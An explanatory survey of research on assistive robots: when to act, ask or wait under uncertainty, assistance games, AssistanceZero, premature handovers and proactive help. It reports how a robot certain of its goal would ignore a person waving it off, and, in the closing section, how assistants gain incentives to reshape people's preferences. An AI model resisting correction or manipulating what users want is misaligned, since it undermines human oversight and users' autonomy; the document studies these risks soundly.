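Suppose a workshop robot is 70% sure that its partner wants the screwdriver next and 30% sure that they want the pliers. Delivering the right tool is worth 1, delivering the wrong one costs c, and waiting is worth 0. If p is the robot's probability for the tool it would bring, then

value of delivering = p − (1 − p) × c

If a wrong tool costs 1, delivering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the robot should go ahead. If a wrong tool costs 3, perhaps because the person has to let go of a half-glued joint to push it away, delivering is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the robot should wait. In general, delivering beats waiting only when

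p > c / (1 + c)

The robot therefore needs to be more than 50% sure when c = 1, 75% sure when c = 3 and 90% sure when c = 9.

The robot could also ask the person. If they always answer correctly and the question takes time and attention worth k, asking is worth 1 − k, which is better than delivering when k is less than (1 − p)(1 + c). Or the robot could start reaching for the screwdriver and switch to the pliers if the person waves it off. If waving also takes time and attention worth k, this is worth 1 − (1 − p) × k, because the person has to react only when the guess is wrong.

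| Option, with p = 0.7 and k = 0.2 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Start, and stop if waved off | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The last option looks best here, but it only works if the person is watching and can stop the robot in time. If they are looking elsewhere, the robot should ask. With c = 3, asking is better than delivering until the robot is 95% sure.

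The burden of a question is hard to measure. Coroiu and colleagues detected no extra mental effort when their system prompted people for ratings, but a tenth question in an hour is probably more of a burden than the first.

The calculation also assumes that a robot that is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. With c = 3, a robot that is 80% sure but right only 55% of the time will deliver and lose 0.8 on average. A robot that overestimates β is especially likely to be overconfident, and once it is almost certain, it won't ask.

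### A reward that only the person knows

An *assistance game* extends this reasoning to a whole task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over it. In each round, both see the state s and choose their actions, a_H and a_R.

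The robot's goal is to increase the person's reward, which is different from adopting the person's desires. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should help them get coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee for itself.

The robot waits or asks when doing so raises the expected total reward, not because a rule of the game requires it. Suppose c = 3 and the person will need the same tool ten times. If the robot delivers its best guess, the first delivery has an expected reward of −0.2, but the person's reaction shows which tool they want, so the other nine earn 1 each, for a total of 8.8. A delivery that isn't worth making once can therefore be worth making as a test. If asking first reduces the reward by 0.2, the total is higher still, at 9.8. Asking remains the better choice until it reduces the reward by 1.2, which is more than any single delivery earns.

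Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let the person stop it. If it is 70% sure of its guess and the person waves it off, it learns that the guess was probably wrong. A robot that is certain of θ learns nothing from the wave, and if it also believes that people sometimes wave by mistake, it will expect to do better by carrying on. This is a serious problem if the robot's prior leaves out what the person wants.

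### When people know the robot is learning

IRL usually assumes that people act as they would if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way can be a poor strategy for the person. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, and a staple 1 − θ.

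If θ = 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that they prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their work is worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own work but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the game's best solution, they make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

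In a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions, demonstrations chosen to inform the robot led to better results than demonstrations chosen to collect the most reward. The informative path visited several valuable areas, while the other went straight to the best one and stayed there. A program chose both kinds of path, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way.

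When a robot learns from implicit signals, the same action can mean something different once the person knows the robot is learning. Someone who reaches for the cheese may be showing the robot what to do next time. Treating every action as teaching did badly in a five-person pilot by Zhao and colleagues, where people were busy with the task. It would be safer for the robot to consider both that the person is teaching and that they are just doing the task, and to give more weight to teaching when the action makes little sense otherwise.

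### Solving the game at scale

When two players both have private information, the time it takes to find their best joint plan can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Assistance games are easier because only θ is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how to turn the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* with a single decision-maker, similar to the box-holding robot's planning problem. The robot then needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ.

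The resulting problem is still hard because, at each step, the planner has to choose a rule for what the person should do under every possible θ. With five actions and ten values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or about 9.8 million.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved a much larger game approximately by fixing a model of the person and training an assistant to work with that model. The assistant helps build a house in the video game *Minecraft* without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

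An assistant trained to help build a house with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Its reward was +1 for each correct block and -1 for each wrong one, so it should have placed any block it was more than 50% sure about. But most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to stop building before it had learned to predict what the house should look like.

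AssistanceZero separates predicting what a person wants from choosing how to help. A neural network predicts the person's plan and next action, and a search program uses those predictions to compare possible moves. In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. An assistant trained with basic PPO built 0%.

The quality of the assistant also depended on the human model used to train it. One model learned to maximise reward with some randomness, roughly as the Boltzmann-rational model assumes. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and it predicted people's actions poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues got better assistants by training them with a model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players.

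Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. When someone broke a block in a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong blocks too. Participants were copying a plan they had been given, so the study shows that the assistant could infer a goal but doesn't show whether it could infer a personal taste.

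*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the person and the assistant play repeatedly, and what the person wants can change each round. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this setting. Over time, the pair earns on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

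The total shortfall from that 63% grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the bound on the average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4). Cutting this bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the person and the assistant agree in advance on a code that links the person's actions to the assistant's strategies. But the person also has to follow a learning algorithm, which is demanding during an everyday task such as making pizza.

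### Why a learned policy can hand over tools too early

Many robots learn to act directly from demonstrations, without inferring a reward or considering how bad a mistake would be. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such robots to help with assembly. Their main system was a *vision-language-action model*, which is first trained on images and text, then trained to produce robot movements.

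The model predicts movements in chunks of 16 steps, which last 1.6 seconds at the training data's rate of ten steps per second. Suppose that in a demonstration the robot holds a screwdriver until the person puts out a hand. One second before the hand appears, the camera shows a person who isn't ready, but the next 16 recorded steps include the start of the handover. The model therefore learns to sometimes start moving while the person is still working. Xu and colleagues call this *action leakage*.

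The robot can reduce the problem by carrying out only the first few steps of each chunk and then predicting again. That makes its movements jerkier, and any chunk could still cross the boundary between waiting and moving.

Their solution keeps the longer chunks but makes waiting more likely:

1. A program finds the places where the robot waited in the demonstrations.
2. When the robot is near one of them, the model generates 16 possible chunks and favours those that end close to the waiting place.
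3. The program also pulls the chosen movement slightly towards that place.

The robot follows the original model outside the waiting places. In effect, the designers accounted for the harm of acting too early, which imitation had left out.

In one test, the robot held an object for five minutes beside someone who never asked for it. When it carried out all 16 steps of each chunk, it made 2.8 premature handovers on average. With both corrections, it made none in eight trials. But the corrections can slow the robot down. In a separate test of 50 handovers, its average reaction time was 0.40 seconds with them and 0.29 seconds without.

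Sixteen people then assembled a radio with two versions of the robot. One carried out four steps at a time without steering, and the other carried out 12 with steering. The 12-step version was significantly faster and had fewer failures that required a reset, and 11 of the 16 people preferred it. But it made more small mistakes, such as having to regrasp an object, and it bumped people's hands eight times, while the four-step version did so once. The questionnaires showed no significant differences, and both versions scored below average for usability.

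The two versions differed in both chunk length and steering, so the study can't show how much each contributed. The robot also didn't learn anything about individual participants. Some people may prefer an early handover, with the tool held out before they reach for it. Xu and colleagues suggest that future work could use steering for personalisation.

### Learning when to leave the choice to the person

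van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024), in *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, combine learning about a person with an explicit penalty for waiting. Their robot arm and a person carry a clothes hanger together between three hanging points. The robot has to infer the person's *intention*, meaning where the hanger should go, and their preference about how to get there, such as whether to rotate it before or after lowering it.

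During each trip, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the destination. Once it knows where the hanger ended up, it uses maximum-entropy IRL to update its estimate of the person's reward function. It first removes any loops from the path, so that a detour caused by its own mistake doesn't look like something the person wanted.

A wrong action costs the robot 1, and waiting when it could have helped costs a smaller amount, w. Looking only one step ahead, it should act when

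p > 1 − w

In the experiment, w was 0.33, so the robot had to be about 67% sure before acting. At a point where two destinations are equally likely, it is only 50% sure, so it waits for the person to lead. In simulations with w = 0.25, the robot learned to wait only at such points. When the penalty for waiting was high enough, it picked a destination at random instead.

In an experiment, 24 people each made nine trips with both this robot and one that copied what the person had done on the last trip from the same starting point. The learning robot took at least as many correct actions as the copying one on most trips, and no more wrong ones overall. People found the task easier with the learning robot, trusted it more and felt that it understood their preferences better. But they didn't use less force with it. They generally had to exert more force when either robot was more active, apparently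 because its straight-line movements felt unnatural.

Acting at 67% confidence was reasonable partly because people could easily overrule the robot when it guessed wrong. *Learning Human Preferences for Physical Human-Robot Cooperation* (van der Spaa, 2024) also describes the controller, which gradually makes the arm less stiff while the person pushes against it and stiffens it again when they stop. People disagreed about how quickly the arm should give way, so a robot may have to learn that preference too.

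### Acting without being asked

The hanger robot at least knows its partner wants to move a hanger. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) describes three levels of help. A *reactive* robot knows the person's goal and how they will pursue it. In *proactive collaboration*, the robot knows only the goal, and in *unprompted assistance*, it has to work out both the goal and how the person will pursue it.

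They measure how much a robot helps by comparing what happens with what the person would have done alone:

net value = change in the value of the goals achieved − change in the cost of achieving them

A robot that puts a bowl on the breakfast table saves the person an action. If it puts the bowl on the wrong shelf, it may create more work than it saves, because the person also has to find the bowl.

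Researchers usually test such robots on fixed recordings of people's routines, in which nobody responds to the robot. Patel and Chernova instead used a language model to simulate people who could accept a placement, undo it or move the object elsewhere. The F-scores of two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, fell from 0.63 and 0.68 on the recordings to 0.22 and 0.002 with the simulated people. For every 100 actions these people would have taken without the robot, STREAK added a net 160 more. Each mistake changed the home, which led to more mistakes, and the robot later trained on the results.

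Patel and Chernova's method, GAP, groups a person's past actions into goals, such as making breakfast, and learns the usual steps for each. It acts only when its confidence is high enough, the timing is right and the person has tended to accept similar help. It also avoids repeating a placement the person has just rejected. GAP saved a net 17.7% of actions, compared with 44.4% for a program that was told what the person would do next. It also left objects in the wrong place for 11.7% of the person's original actions, and the 17.7% doesn't account for these errors.

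GAP was right 62% of the time when it helped with a current goal and 53% of the time when it prepared for a future one. If every mistake took one action to undo, preparing would help overall only if it was right more than half the time, so it was barely worthwhile. It would be harmful if people minded mistakes even slightly more than they valued help. The simulations covered only three households, and a language model may not react to a misplaced bowl as the bowl's owner would.

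### When the robot's help changes what people want

GAP's simulated people changed their actions in response to the robot but kept the same goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise keep the person's preferences, θ, fixed during a game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change, but not in response to the assistant. Help from a real robot could change what people want. Someone whose robot always brings the sauce first may come to like making pizza that way, which is different from still preferring another order but giving up on correcting the robot.

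*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system designed as if people's preferences were fixed can have an incentive to change them in ways people wouldn't want.

Suppose a cook wants cheese first, and each pizza made that way is worth 2 to them. After three sauce-first pizzas, they would come to prefer that order. Because the robot is quicker with the sauce, each sauce-first pizza would then be worth 3. A pizza made in an order the cook doesn't want is worth 0. Over ten pizzas, the robot's best plan depends on which preference counts:

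| Preference used to judge the pizzas | Always cheese first | Always sauce first |
|---|---|---|
| The cook's preference at the time of each pizza | 20 | 21 |
| The cook's preference before the robot arrived | 20 | 0 |
| The cook's preference after the last pizza | 20 | 30 |

A robot that tries to satisfy the cook at every moment has an incentive to change the cook's mind over three pizzas. The incentive is even stronger if the robot judges everything by the cook's final preference. Using the original preference removes the incentive, but the robot would then keep serving cheese first even if the cook found a better recipe and changed their mind on their own.

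The robot could instead count only the preferences the cook would have developed without it. That allows for ordinary changes of mind, but the robot can't observe what those preferences would have been. This approach would also rule out welcome influence, such as helping a nervous cook come to enjoy cooking. A more cautious rule would let the robot act only when the cook would approve both before and after the change. In this example, the rule would stop the robot from changing the cook's taste, but in other cases it could stop the robot from helping at all.

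Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. Planning less far ahead can help. A robot that considers only the next pizza would choose cheese first, because it gains nothing from changing the cook's taste. But it could still change that taste by accident, for instance by bringing the sauce first whenever the cheese was hard to reach.
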